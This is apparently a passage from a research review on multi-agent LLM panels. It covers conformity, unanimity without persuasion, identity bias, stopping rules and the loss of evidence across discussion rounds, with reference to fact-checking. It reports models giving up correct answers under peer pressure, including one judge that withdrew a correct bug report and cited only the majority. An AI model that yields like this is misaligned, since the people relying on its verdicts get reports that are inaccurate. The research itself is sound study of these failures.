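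Comparing individual problems gives better evidence of real losses. A panel of Ministral copies attempted 100 mathematics problems three times each. In 100 of these 300 attempts, the panel was right after the copies revised their answers alone but wrong after they discussed them, while the reverse happened in only 17. In 56 of those 100 attempts, most of the copies had been right before the discussion began.

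Much of this damage may have come from the longer prompt. Adding unrelated text alone lowered Ministral's accuracy from 48.3 to 31.3 percent, a drop of 17 points, compared with the 27.6-point gap between revising alone and discussion. Length was also a problem on the exam questions, where a 350-token limit on each output cut off 82.2 percent of Ministral's last-round discussion outputs before they stated an answer. The panel scored 40.7 percent with that limit and 62.0 percent with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Unrelated text hurt the other two models much less, and Qwen did better on mathematics with unrelated text than with its peers' reasoning.

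A short test of Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, suggests that newer models may give up correct answers less often. It changed at most 6.1 percent of its answers in any round and gave up very few correct ones. On 100 exam questions, discussion raised its accuracy from 86 to 90 percent, while revising without discussion raised it to 87 percent.

### Changes that need no peers

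According to *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), earlier conformity tests, some of which drew on Asch's experiments with people, found that models change more answers after seeing others' answers. Some of those tests counted any later agreement with the group as conformity, including changes that would have happened anyway.

To separate the two, Hao and colleagues gave 4,900 exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 first answers. Each copy then answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. The first condition showed it only its own answer, the second added the other four copies' answers, and the third also added the reasoning behind those answers.

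The copies changed 37 percent of their answers without seeing any peers' answers. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29.3 percent to a peer's answer when they saw peers' answers without the reasoning. Hao and colleagues count only these switches as conformity, because the copies had seen no reasons. In another 487 cases, a copy kept its answer under both conditions and adopted a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning.

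| What preceded the change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

About half of the harmful changes in the table therefore happened with no other copy to follow. The true share may be higher, because each copy reconsidered alone only once and GPT-4o's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. On a set of graduate-level science questions, pairs of identical calls disagreed 22 percent of the time. Some of the switches counted as conformity may therefore be due to chance.

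The wording of the instruction also affects how often a model changes its answer. On the same science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent of its answers when told to "answer this question again" and 16.7 percent when told to "reconsider". Telling models on a panel to update their answers may have a similar effect, whatever their peers wrote.

Newer models differ widely in how often they change their answers. On the questions where its copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers when it could not see its peers' answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent. Of the answers they kept in that condition, DeepSeek switched about 22 percent to a peer's answer when it could see them, and Qwen about 39 percent. Overall, Qwen3-Plus changed its answers less often when it could see its peers' answers (48 percent) than when it could not, perhaps because their answers steadied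 it.

For GPT-4o, harmful and corrective changes cancelled out in the final vote. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority answer was right 77.35 percent of the time both after reconsidering alone and after reading peers' reasoning, although reading peers' reasoning used 57 percent more tokens.

### How many peers disagree

The number of peers who share a model's answer strongly affects whether the model keeps it. The next table covers GPT-4o copies that had kept their answers when reconsidering alone. It shows the percentage that then switched, grouped by how many of the four peers had given the same first answer as the copy. The corrective columns include only cases where at least one peer was right.

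| Peers who agreed | Harmful, answers only | Harmful, with reasoning | Corrective, answers only | Corrective, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4 | 95.9 | 60.1 | 75.8 |
| 1 | 41.6 | 61.3 | 47.9 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 24.9 | 34.0 | 43.5 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 18.9 | 14.8 |

When a copy of the model was the only one with the correct answer, it gave that answer up about two thirds of the time after seeing just the other copies' answers, and almost always after seeing their reasoning too. A copy rarely gave up a correct answer that three others shared.

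After adjusting for the number of supporters, Hao and colleagues still found that wrong copies switched to the right answer more often (33 percent) than right copies switched to a wrong one (24 percent). With reasoning, the figures were 40 and 32 percent. But a wrong copy can only adopt the right answer if a peer has it, and in 49 percent of cases no peer did.

The researchers then controlled the peers' answers to isolate the effect of how many were right. They took 250 questions that a copy had got wrong and showed it four peer answers without reasons. When none of the four was right, the copy's accuracy was 5.6 percent. With one right answer against three that agreed on a wrong one, it was 14.0 percent. Two right answers raised it to 61.2 percent and three to 89.2 percent. A lone dissenter that gives the correct verdict without reasons is therefore unlikely to correct a model like this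 one.

Wu and colleagues saw the same pull toward the majority in their logic puzzles, where the models also argued. Models that began a round in a correct majority ended it correct more than 97 percent of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority seldom left it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4 percent of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0 percent and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6 percent. These models had no correct answer to give up, but their low rates show that a correct dissenter faces a majority whose members rarely change their answers. Discussion still raised accuracy in these puzzles, and the rare cases in which a model left a wrong majority had the strongest positive link with the final score.

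### Good arguments and convincing bad ones

Models on a panel are supposed to switch answers after reading a sound argument, but they also switch after reading unsound ones. Hao and colleagues showed models a wrong answer from a single peer and varied what accompanied it. The prompt presented the correct answer as the model's own earlier one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

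| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| With an assertion that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| With general text that does not solve the problem | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| With plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had been easy to mislead, so these rates are much higher than in an ordinary discussion, and the comparison between models favours the other two. The differences within each column are more informative. All three models followed plausible wrong reasoning most often. Text that only looked like reasoning swayed GPT-4o, but DeepSeek adopted the wrong answer less often after such text than after a bare assertion. The messages also differed in length, which may explain part of the effect.

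Models respond to the content of arguments, but they can't always distinguish sound arguments from unsound ones. Zhao and colleagues found that correct arguments shift two small models towards the correct answer. Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the arguments in their puzzles. Models that followed highly rated arguments ended up correct more than 90 percent of the time. Those that did not were correct less than 55 percent of the time, with one exception. DeepSeek-R1 may have given higher ratings to arguments whose conclusions it recognised as right, which would exaggerate the difference.

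### Who is speaking

Standard prompts tell a model which answer is its own and which came from someone else. The team that proposed the urn model, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, extended it to include the effect of these labels. Instead of one ball for each answer, a model now adds w_own balls for its own answer and w_peer for its peer's. If the two answers differ, the probability of adopting the peer's answer minus the probability of keeping its own is

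[(α_peer − α_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / total number of balls after the update

where α_peer and α_own are the balls that the model already had for each answer. Suppose it had six for its own and four for the peer's. With equal weights of one, the count becomes seven to five, and the model will probably keep its answer. If the peer's answer counts three times as much, the count becomes seven to seven, and the model is equally likely to do either, although it has learned nothing new about the question.

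To measure this, Choi and colleagues removed the labels, so that the model saw the same answers without knowing which was its own. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, with each model seeing one peer's answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the labels made the model more likely to favor its peer's answer over its own. Both exceptions involved Mistral 7B. The effect was largest for Qwen2.5 32B. On medical questions with labels, it adopted its peer's answer in 80.0 percent of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2 percent. Without labels, the figures were 51.2 and 48.8 percent.

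The peer was a copy of the same model, so once the labels were removed, neither answer had an advantage on average, and an even split does not show that the model had begun to judge the answers on their merits. The changes in accuracy are stronger evidence. In the same test, the rate at which the model gave up a correct answer to a wrong peer fell by 64.3 percent, while the rate at which it accepted a correction fell by only 14.9 percent.

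Hiding identities is therefore a promising remedy, and it needs no training. But the reductions are relative, so the effect on the panel depends on how many correct and incorrect answers it starts with. Removing the labels also doesn't hide the majority, because a model that reads four answers can still detect that three agree.

Models' tendency to adopt a peer's answer may come from training. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters may reward agreement, and Wynn and colleagues raise the same possibility. Neither team tested this, which would require comparing a model before and after such training. The effect of labels is consistent with this explanation, but a model might also take another answer in the prompt as a hint that its own was wrong.

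### Stated confidence

A panel could protect correct answers by having each model report its confidence if confidence tracked correctness, but in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment it hardly did. Before discussion, between 78.5 and 95.6 percent of the confidence scores were the maximum of 100, depending on the model, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was between 0.02 and 0.17. After discussion, copies of Ministral reported an average confidence of 98.1 on the mathematics problems but got 14.4 percent of them right. Discussion also narrowed the already small difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

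Wu and colleagues let the models solving their puzzles see one another's confidence and found no significant effect on accuracy. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often remain overconfident in wrong answers even after calibration, which adjusts their stated confidence to match how often they are right. Wu, Song and colleagues also tested an existing method that uses confidence to decide which answers models see. With Qwen3-8B, the method scored 1.8 points lower than ordinary discussion on mathematics and 1.7 points higher on other questions.

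### Encouraging independence and limiting who sees whom

Prompting models to think for themselves can make them less likely to give up their answers, but it helps only if someone already knows which models are right. Hao and colleagues tried such a prompt on copies of GPT-4o, in the fifth of cases where a statistical model predicted that a copy was most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Switches from right to wrong answers fell by 1.4 percentage points, but switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably change. When they used the answer key to select copies that were right and at high risk of switching, the same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points.

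Another option is to show each model fewer of its peers. Bertalanič and Fortuna showed each copy of Qwen2.5 7B two randomly chosen peers instead of nine. This halved the number of tokens but barely changed accuracy, which was 59.7 percent on mathematics and 60.7 percent on exam questions. Both scores were still lower than when the copies revised alone.

Choosing the peers deliberately may work better. The method in *Group Perspective Matters* measures how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are after each round. A small program uses these similarities to select which models' answers each model will read next, and another adjusts how much randomness goes into each model's output. Both programs learn by trial and error on questions with known answers, while the language models stay unchanged.

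With three copies of Qwen3-8B, this method was more accurate on average than ordinary discussion, scoring 72.3 percent against 65.3 on four mathematics tests and 73.7 against 65.5 on four sets of other questions. It also beat votes among independent answers. On mathematics, a vote among 16 answers scored 66.6 percent and used about twice as many tokens. On TruthfulQA, the test closest to fact-checking, which asks about common misconceptions, the method scored 80.8 percent, compared with 68.8 for ordinary discussion and 74.0 for an independent vote.

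More capable models gained too. On three mathematics tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6 percent, up from 49.3 with ordinary discussion, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 58.4, up from 51.1. One of these tests has only 30 problems, of which Claude solved 23 instead of 18.

These are the largest gains from any of the remedies, but they may not all come from reducing conformity. The programs were trained using correct answers, which ordinary discussion and voting do not use, and they changed the randomness of the outputs as well as the choice of peers. A fact-checking panel would need claims with reliable verdicts to train such programs. Those claims might not have to resemble the new ones closely, since training on one mathematics test also helped on others.

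## What does agreement among the models show?

Suppose five checkers judge a claim that is as likely to be true as false. Each works alone and is right 70 percent of the time, and all five reach the same verdict. The odds that they are right are

(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

which is a probability of 98.6 percent. If four of them merely copied the first, there is only one opinion, and the probability stays at 70 percent. A three-to-two majority of independent checkers would be worth exactly as much.

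Partial copying does nearly as much damage as full copying. If the five models share one answer on half of all claims and judge the other half independently, a unanimous verdict is right only 74 percent of the time, because most unanimous verdicts come from the claims where they share an answer.

Real panels can resemble this last case even before the models discuss anything. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without seeing the others' answers, each model decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking a claim against a passage. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9 percent of them, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.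 Based on the correlation between their errors, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. "Right" here means matching the majority of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed with one another, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

### One round of discussion

Discussion can make unanimity far more common without making the verdicts much more accurate. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whether 600 short programs were correct. The models first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three later rounds, every model saw the other six verdicts without names, along with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, before voting again. Shu ran the programs on a full set of tests to check the verdicts. The table covers the 291 programs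 for which all seven models gave readable verdicts in every round.

| | Blind vote | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panels (%) | 39.5 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| Single verdicts changed since the last round (%) | – | 11.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Majority right (%) | 91.8 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 |

After discussion, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, down from 24, but unanimous errors rose from 8 to 22.

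Shu stresses that the panel had been split on two thirds of its errors before the discussion erased the disagreement, but 60 percent of all the blind votes were split. Disagreement therefore gave little warning of error in this set, where unanimous blind verdicts were right 93 percent of the time and split ones 91 percent. It was more informative across all 600 programs, where the blind majority was right on 65.3 percent of the 98 programs that divided the judges four to three and on 85.5 percent of the rest.

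Most of those close cases are missing from the 291. Shu dropped a program as soon as any judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which removed 277 programs in the first round of discussion. The judges had split four to three on 31.1 percent of these, compared with 3.7 percent of the programs that remained. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, contributed to 256 of the 277 removals. In a panel without it, unanimity rose about as much, from 55.4 to 95.3 percent, but again on only about half of the programs. The results therefore don't show how discussion would have changed the votes on the hardest cases.

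The task also involved code rather than factual claims. A program's correctness depends on what it does when it runs, while judging a claim may require deciding which of two sources is better. Shu did find the same pattern on 141 mathematics problems, where one round raised unanimity from 73.8 to 97.2 percent and the number of unanimous errors from one to seven.

### Agreement without persuasion

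The judges might have agreed because they convinced one another. To test this, Shu repeated the first round of discussion, starting from the same blind votes but changing what the judges saw. The next table covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every condition.

| What the judges saw before deciding again | Unanimous afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, only a request for a careful second look | 83.6 |
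| Random verdicts with stock phrases as reasons | 78.2 |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6 |
| The real verdicts and the reasons | 93.9 |

Before the models reconsidered or discussed their answers, 43.2 percent of the panels were unanimous. Having the models reconsider without discussion produced four fifths of the rise in unanimity that full discussion produced. Sharing reasons along with verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points more than sharing verdicts alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1), and some of that difference may come from the longer prompt.

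The judges changed between 10.4 and 11.8 percent of their verdicts in every condition. The verdicts they were shown mainly affected the direction of those changes. In the full discussion, 96.3 percent of the changes went towards the majority the judge had seen, compared with 89.5 percent when the verdicts shown were random. One judge correctly found a bug but then withdrew its objection, citing the majority of reviewers and nothing in the code.

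It is unclear why seven different models converge when each reconsiders its verdict without discussion. Models that were uncertain may have defaulted to "correct", which made up 82 percent of the blind verdicts. The effect may also be particular to this panel, because Batra and colleagues found a much weaker one in panels of three copies of a small model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma-4-E4B). On questions where the copies initially disagreed, 94 to 99 percent of the panels were unanimous after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with about 36 percent after twelve rounds of revision without discussion.

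In those panels, too, agreement grew much faster than accuracy. After three rounds, discussion had raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point over the first vote, but the panels were unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than when the copies revised their answers alone. When a panel that began split two to one became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83 percent of the time. After twelve rounds of discussion, three copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after revising alone.

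A model's written reasons are a poor guide to whether an argument persuaded it. Batra and colleagues took cases in which a model changed its answer during discussion, and made the model answer immediately after reading its peers' responses, before it could write any reasoning. In 49 to 65 percent of cases, depending on the model, it already gave the answer it would later argue for. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni (2026) examined the internal activity of four open models that had yielded to a unanimous majority, and could often still detect the intermediate fact behind a model's original answer. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model still favoured that answer. Ni could still detect the fact after removing the earlier answer from the prompt, so the model could have worked out the fact again from the question.

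Even a description of how the models relate to one another can produce agreement. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that describing the relations as more positive leads the models to all settle on a wrong answer for a larger share of the questions they initially disputed.

### How a panel came to agree

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, measured how often models that disagree at first end up agreeing on a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B answered 4,158 ten-option exam questions separately and then discussed them for three rounds. They disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (23.9 percent) all three ended up giving the same wrong answer. The share ranged from 12.1 percent in mathematics to 34.8 percent in law.

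It is unclear how many of these errors discussion caused, because there was no condition in which the models revised alone. But it still matters how a panel reached its agreement. The models ended in agreement on 4,020 questions and were right on 85 percent of them. About a quarter of the unanimous answers were wrong where the models had disagreed at first, compared with only about 5 percent where they had agreed from the start. Someone who sees only the final votes cannot tell these two groups apart.

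Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, also found that consensus was only weakly related to correctness. On 100 exam questions, the correlation between the two was 0.17 to 0.20 for panels built from GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers then scored the discussions. Their measure of premature consensus was the share of the total narrowing of opinion that happened in a single round. Other measures reflected how often models changed their answers for good reasons and how evenly they influenced one another.

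The average of these scores correlated with correctness at 0.52 to 0.57. When the first majority was wrong, panels with high scores still reached the right answer in 74 percent of cases, and panels with low scores in 40 percent. Part of this relationship follows from how the scores work, because a panel cannot recover from a wrong majority unless some models switch, and well-argued switches raise the scores. The language model that rated the arguments may also, as in the logic puzzles, have favoured correct conclusions.

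### A stopping rule that can decline to answer

Many systems end a discussion as soon as the models agree. Wang and colleagues replaced this rule with one based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. In each round, every model states a probability for each option, and the system averages them to get p(y) for option y. The researchers first did this for half of the questions, whose answers they used for calibration. For each one they calculated 1 − p(correct option), and they chose a cutoff q that about 95 percent of these values did not exceed. For a new question, the system keeps every option with

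p(y) ≥ 1 − q

If exactly one option remains, the system gives that answer. If several remain, or none, a person decides.

In mathematics, q was 0.740 after the last round, so the rule kept only options with an average probability of at least 26 percent. In law, q was 0.997 because the models had sometimes given the correct option almost no probability. The rule therefore had to keep options with as little as 0.3 percent, and on average almost seven of the ten remained.

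The method guarantees that the set contains the correct answer at least 95 percent of the time on average, provided that the new questions resemble the calibration questions and the round is fixed in advance. It does not guarantee that a lone remaining answer is right 95 percent of the time. The guarantee also does not cover a system that stops at the first round with only one option left. Wang and colleagues used the rule this way in the next table. The accuracy figures exclude questions settled in the last round.

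| Subject | Answered, stopping at agreement (%) | Right (%) | Answered, new rule (%) | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 87.7 | 67.9 | 6.2 | 90.0 |
| Health | 93.4 | 84.8 | 34.2 | 93.0 |
| Engineering | 90.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 95.5 |
| Physics | 95.1 | 90.9 | 87.2 | 95.7 |
| Mathematics | 97.8 | 94.9 | 98.2 | 94.6 |

The new rule gains accuracy by leaving difficult questions to people, and the models reason no better than before. It gains 22 points of accuracy on the legal questions it answers, but leaves 94 percent of the legal questions undecided. It does not help in mathematics.

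Wang and colleagues also applied the rule to the final answers on which all three models agreed. It held back 81.9 percent of the 586 wrong answers and 31.9 percent of the 3,434 right ones. About 96 percent of the remaining unanimous answers were right, up from 85 percent. A much simpler rule, which answers only if the leading option has an average probability of at least 95 percent, did about as well, holding back 79.4 percent of the wrong answers and 26.8 percent of the right ones, but the conformal rule also gives the reviewer a shortlist. In fact-checking, its guarantee could easily fail, because new claims often concern events that the claims used for calibration did not cover.

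*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes another stopping rule, a statistical test applied to a judge model's ratings of how much the panel agrees. The test may shorten debates, but it measures agreement rather than correctness.

### How a slight preference becomes a consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains rapid agreement with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Each panel member chooses between two options, counted as +1 and −1, and m is the average choice. A value of 0.1 means that 55 percent favour the first option. From one round to the next,

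m(t + 1) = tanh[(λz · m(t) + b) / T]

Here λ is the strength of conformity, z is the number of peers each member sees, b is the members' own bias, and T is the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. Okawa's full version adds random variation for small panels.

If the members have no bias of their own, a small lean toward one answer grows when λz/T is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. When λz/T is 2, a lean of 0.1 grows to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 in four rounds, so a 55 percent majority becomes one of 93 percent. When it is 0.5, the same lean shrinks to 0.05 and then 0.025. The change at 1 is abrupt in a very large population, as when a cooling metal becomes magnetic, but gradual in a panel of three to ten models.

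Okawa tested this with eleven models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B, on tasks without a correct answer, such as choosing between the letters O and I. At low temperature, small biases grew into almost complete agreement within a few rounds. Panels that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek agreed less strongly than panels of three copies of one model. In a more realistic test, six copies of one model compared chatbot replies. At low temperature, copies of GPT-3.5 came to favour replies written by GPT-3.5 and agreed less with human ratings.

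Conformity may not explain all of this. Okawa estimated λ from the discussions in a task about gender bias and found negative values for GPT models, which means they tended to move away from their peers. GPT-4.1 Nano still reached biased agreement on that task at low temperature. Copies that share a bias and have little randomness will give the same answer whether or not they conform.

The main tasks also leave out how evidence can move members towards a right answer. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) presents a model that includes each member's accuracy and how often members withhold their disagreement. In this model, if members withhold disagreement less often than a critical rate, a correct minority can persuade the rest, and discussion can beat a vote even when the initial majority is wrong.

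### Voting or required consensus

A panel can vote at the end of its discussion, or it can continue until enough members accept one answer. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared the two methods using panels of three copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Consensus scored 2.8 points higher on average across three sets of exam questions. Voting scored 13.2 points higher on average across three reasoning tasks, with gaps of 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on yes-or-no questions that need several steps. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the decision rule from that of discussion length, since the consensus panels stopped after 1.42 rounds on average and the voting panels after 3.38.

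The consensus panels did better than the voting panels on reading questions that had no answer in the text, especially under stricter rules such as unanimity. The same might hold for claims that call for a "not enough evidence" verdict, but this is uncertain because Kaesberg and colleagues did not test fact-checking.

The form of the vote also mattered. When models could approve any number of answers, they often approved all of them, and 59 percent of these discussions ended without a decision. More rounds before the vote tended to lower accuracy slightly. In the standard procedure, the first model drafts an answer and the others respond in turn. When every model drafted its own answer first, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions rose by 3.3 points on average.

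Longer discussion does not reliably expose false agreement either. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), panels judged whether documents were relevant to search queries. Panels agreed on 651 cases after the first round and still agreed on 96 percent of them after the second. The researchers measured spurious consensus at 5.0 percent after one round and 5.1 percent after five. Discussion beyond two rounds pushed the cases that were still unclear towards a wrong verdict of "irrelevant".

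### When to check the evidence and when to overrule the majority

A panel should record its votes before any model sees another's answer or reviews its own. These first votes distinguish early agreement from agreement that formed later, and they show which claims a human or a search tool should check first. Unanimous first votes still need spot checks, since Kohli's nine models all gave the same wrong answer for 29 pairs of sentences without any discussion.

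Outside verification that counts as a single vote also works best before discussion. Shu ran each program on a fifth of its tests and let the result replace one judge's vote. With seven voters, this can change the outcome only when the split is four to three. Before discussion, replacing each judge in turn changed the majority in 8 of 2,037 trials, all of them corrections, but on only two programs. After one round of discussion, the same test results changed no majorities. The loss was small in this set of mostly easy programs, but one vote can't change the outcome on any panel that is close to unanimous.

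A fact-checking system can decide a verdict by weighing the evidence instead of counting how many models agree. In the Norhaven example, the passage about running the tap should settle the verdict no matter how many models overlooked it.

A dissenting model is harder to assess without such evidence. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 discussed 1,754 questions for two rounds. They ended with a two-to-one split on 686 questions, possibly because each model had a different role and one was told to resist conformity. The dissenter was right on 175 of these (25.5 percent). The paper attributes this to errors that the models share, but independent checkers would produce a similar figure. If three independent checkers are each right 70 percent of the time on true-or-false claims, the dissenter is right in 30 percent of two-to-one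 splits.

Since the majority is usually right, overruling it helps only if something besides the dissent suggests the minority is right. He and colleagues compared three ways of deciding.

| Who decides | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the discussion | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| A small trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

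The classifier is a set of decision trees that uses 22 features of the discussion. It relied most on how much endorsement each side's reasoning had received, then on the number of models that had switched without a substantive reason and the difference in argument quality. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features, but the gain was still 1.43 points without them.

The gain is probably somewhat too high, because He and colleagues chose the threshold for overruling separately for each test, using the same predictions they then scored. With one threshold for all six tests, also chosen on those predictions, the gain was 1.08 points. A new panel would also need questions with known answers to train its own classifier.

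Checking the exact point where the models disagree looks more promising. The method in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares the evidence at the step where competing solutions diverge. On school mathematics, it chose the right answer in 65 percent of cases where only a minority had it and in 97 percent where the majority did. At those rates, it corrects more majority answers than it spoils if the minority is right in more than about 4 percent of the cases. A fact-checking panel could similarly examine the passage that one side cites and the other ignores.

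## What happens to the evidence from round to round?

Some procedures give every model the evidence again in every round. Others show it only once, and after that the models read only one another's messages, so a fact is lost if none of them repeats it.

### Counting the facts that survive

Wan and colleagues followed individual facts through discussions in which the models saw the evidence only once. They used 1,044 news articles and 710 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each text came with a yes-or-no question that people tend to disagree about. GPT-5 prepared the texts in four steps:

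1. It split each text into atomic facts, about 47 for a news article.
2. It merged overlapping facts and removed minor ones, which left about 16.
3. It marked a fact as critical if it could influence the answer to the question. About eight of the 16 were critical.
4. It dealt the facts into four subsets, which could overlap. No subset held every fact, but every fact was in at least one. A typical news subset held five facts, four of them critical.

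Which facts count as critical is partly subjective. Human annotators asked to pick the critical fact from a pair chose the same one as GPT-5 about 77 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing.

Each model received one subset of the facts and an assigned answer, and had to mention all of its facts in its first message. In each of the three rounds that followed, it read its own last message and its peers' messages, then wrote a paragraph with its updated view. It was instructed to keep the facts and details it knew, but the prompt no longer contained its subset. After each round, GPT-5 listed which of the original facts each message expressed.

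The table covers panels of copies that discussed news articles, where each copy read what all the others wrote. It shows the percentage of critical facts that at least one copy still mentioned.

| Model | First messages | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 65.9 | 43.5 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.9 | 84.9 | 72.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 99.8 | 92.4 | 80.0 | 71.5 |

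With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, about five of an article's eight critical facts remained after one round, and between two and three after the last. The two newer models lost about half as much. GPT-4.1 may have lost more because it writes more briefly. When asked what a news article was about, it averaged 87 words, while the other two averaged 133 and 146.

The facts that stayed in the discussions were somewhat more general than those that disappeared. One discussion concerned a woman whose boyfriend had not renewed his passport before a trip they had both paid for. She planned to stop reminding him and, if necessary, to travel alone. A copy of GPT-4.1 first wrote that the passport had expired in May 2018 and that the couple had been together for over a year. By the last round, its message discussed reminders and boundaries and no longer mentioned the passport.

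### How much of the loss comes from discussion?

Some of these facts would have disappeared without discussion, because a model that keeps rewriting a paragraph tends to shorten it. To measure this loss, Wan and colleagues had copies of GPT-4.1 revise their own messages three times without reading anyone else's. On the news articles, the copies lost 19.2 percent of the critical facts, compared with 67.8 percent in discussion. Rewriting alone therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the loss.

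The cause of the rest is less clear. A copy in discussion has to fit its reaction to several other messages into one paragraph, which leaves less room for facts. Bertalanič and Fortuna separated the effect of a longer prompt from that of peers' reasoning by showing models unrelated text, but this experiment had no condition with unrelated text.

Only the models' messages carried over from one round to the next, so once every message omitted a fact, no model could look it up. Counting the facts in the messages is therefore a reasonable way to measure how much evidence was lost. If the evidence had stayed in the prompt, the models could still have used facts they didn't mention, and the same counts might have shown only that their messages had become shorter.

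The scores for individual models are harder to defend, because they also fall when a model picks up facts from its peers. On the average news article, a model that kept all of its critical facts and learned all the others would score about 46 percent. Copies of Qwen3.5 Flash averaged 45.3 percent after one round, which is close to what a perfect exchange of facts would produce and doesn't necessarily mean that they lost more than half of their facts. GPT-4.1's final score of 14.5 percent is too low for an exchange of facts to explain.

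### Does the lost evidence change the verdict?

Losing facts is harmless if the remaining ones support the same conclusion. Wan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the full list of facts and a shorter list of those that at least one copy of the model still mentioned, and asked whether the shorter list would seriously mislead a reader. GPT-5 judged that it would for 34 percent of the news articles after one round and 58 percent after three.

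The researchers also ran discussions on 100 Reddit posts where human readers almost all agreed and where a single model gave the right judgment from the full text. After discussion, 19.2 percent of the panels' judgments were wrong. The procedure as a whole led to these errors, but the missing facts did not necessarily cause them. The models also started with incomplete evidence and with answers the researchers had assigned to them, and some errors were likely because the test included only posts that the single model had judged correctly.

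The paper also reports that in 59 to 76 percent of cases, the panel's majority matched the answer that the same model gave directly. This finding seems to me open to two readings.

Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that panels default to the answer the model would have given without the evidence. But the model gave its direct answer after reading the full text, so a match could equally mean that the panel reached the conclusion the evidence supports.

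Telling the models to be stubborn preserved their disagreement, but they dropped about as many facts as before. A mixed panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 kept 59.8 percent of the critical facts, while a panel of three GPT versions kept 35.7 percent. Most of this advantage probably came from including two models that drop fewer facts, rather than from diversity itself, because panels made up of only one of the three models kept 56 percent on average.

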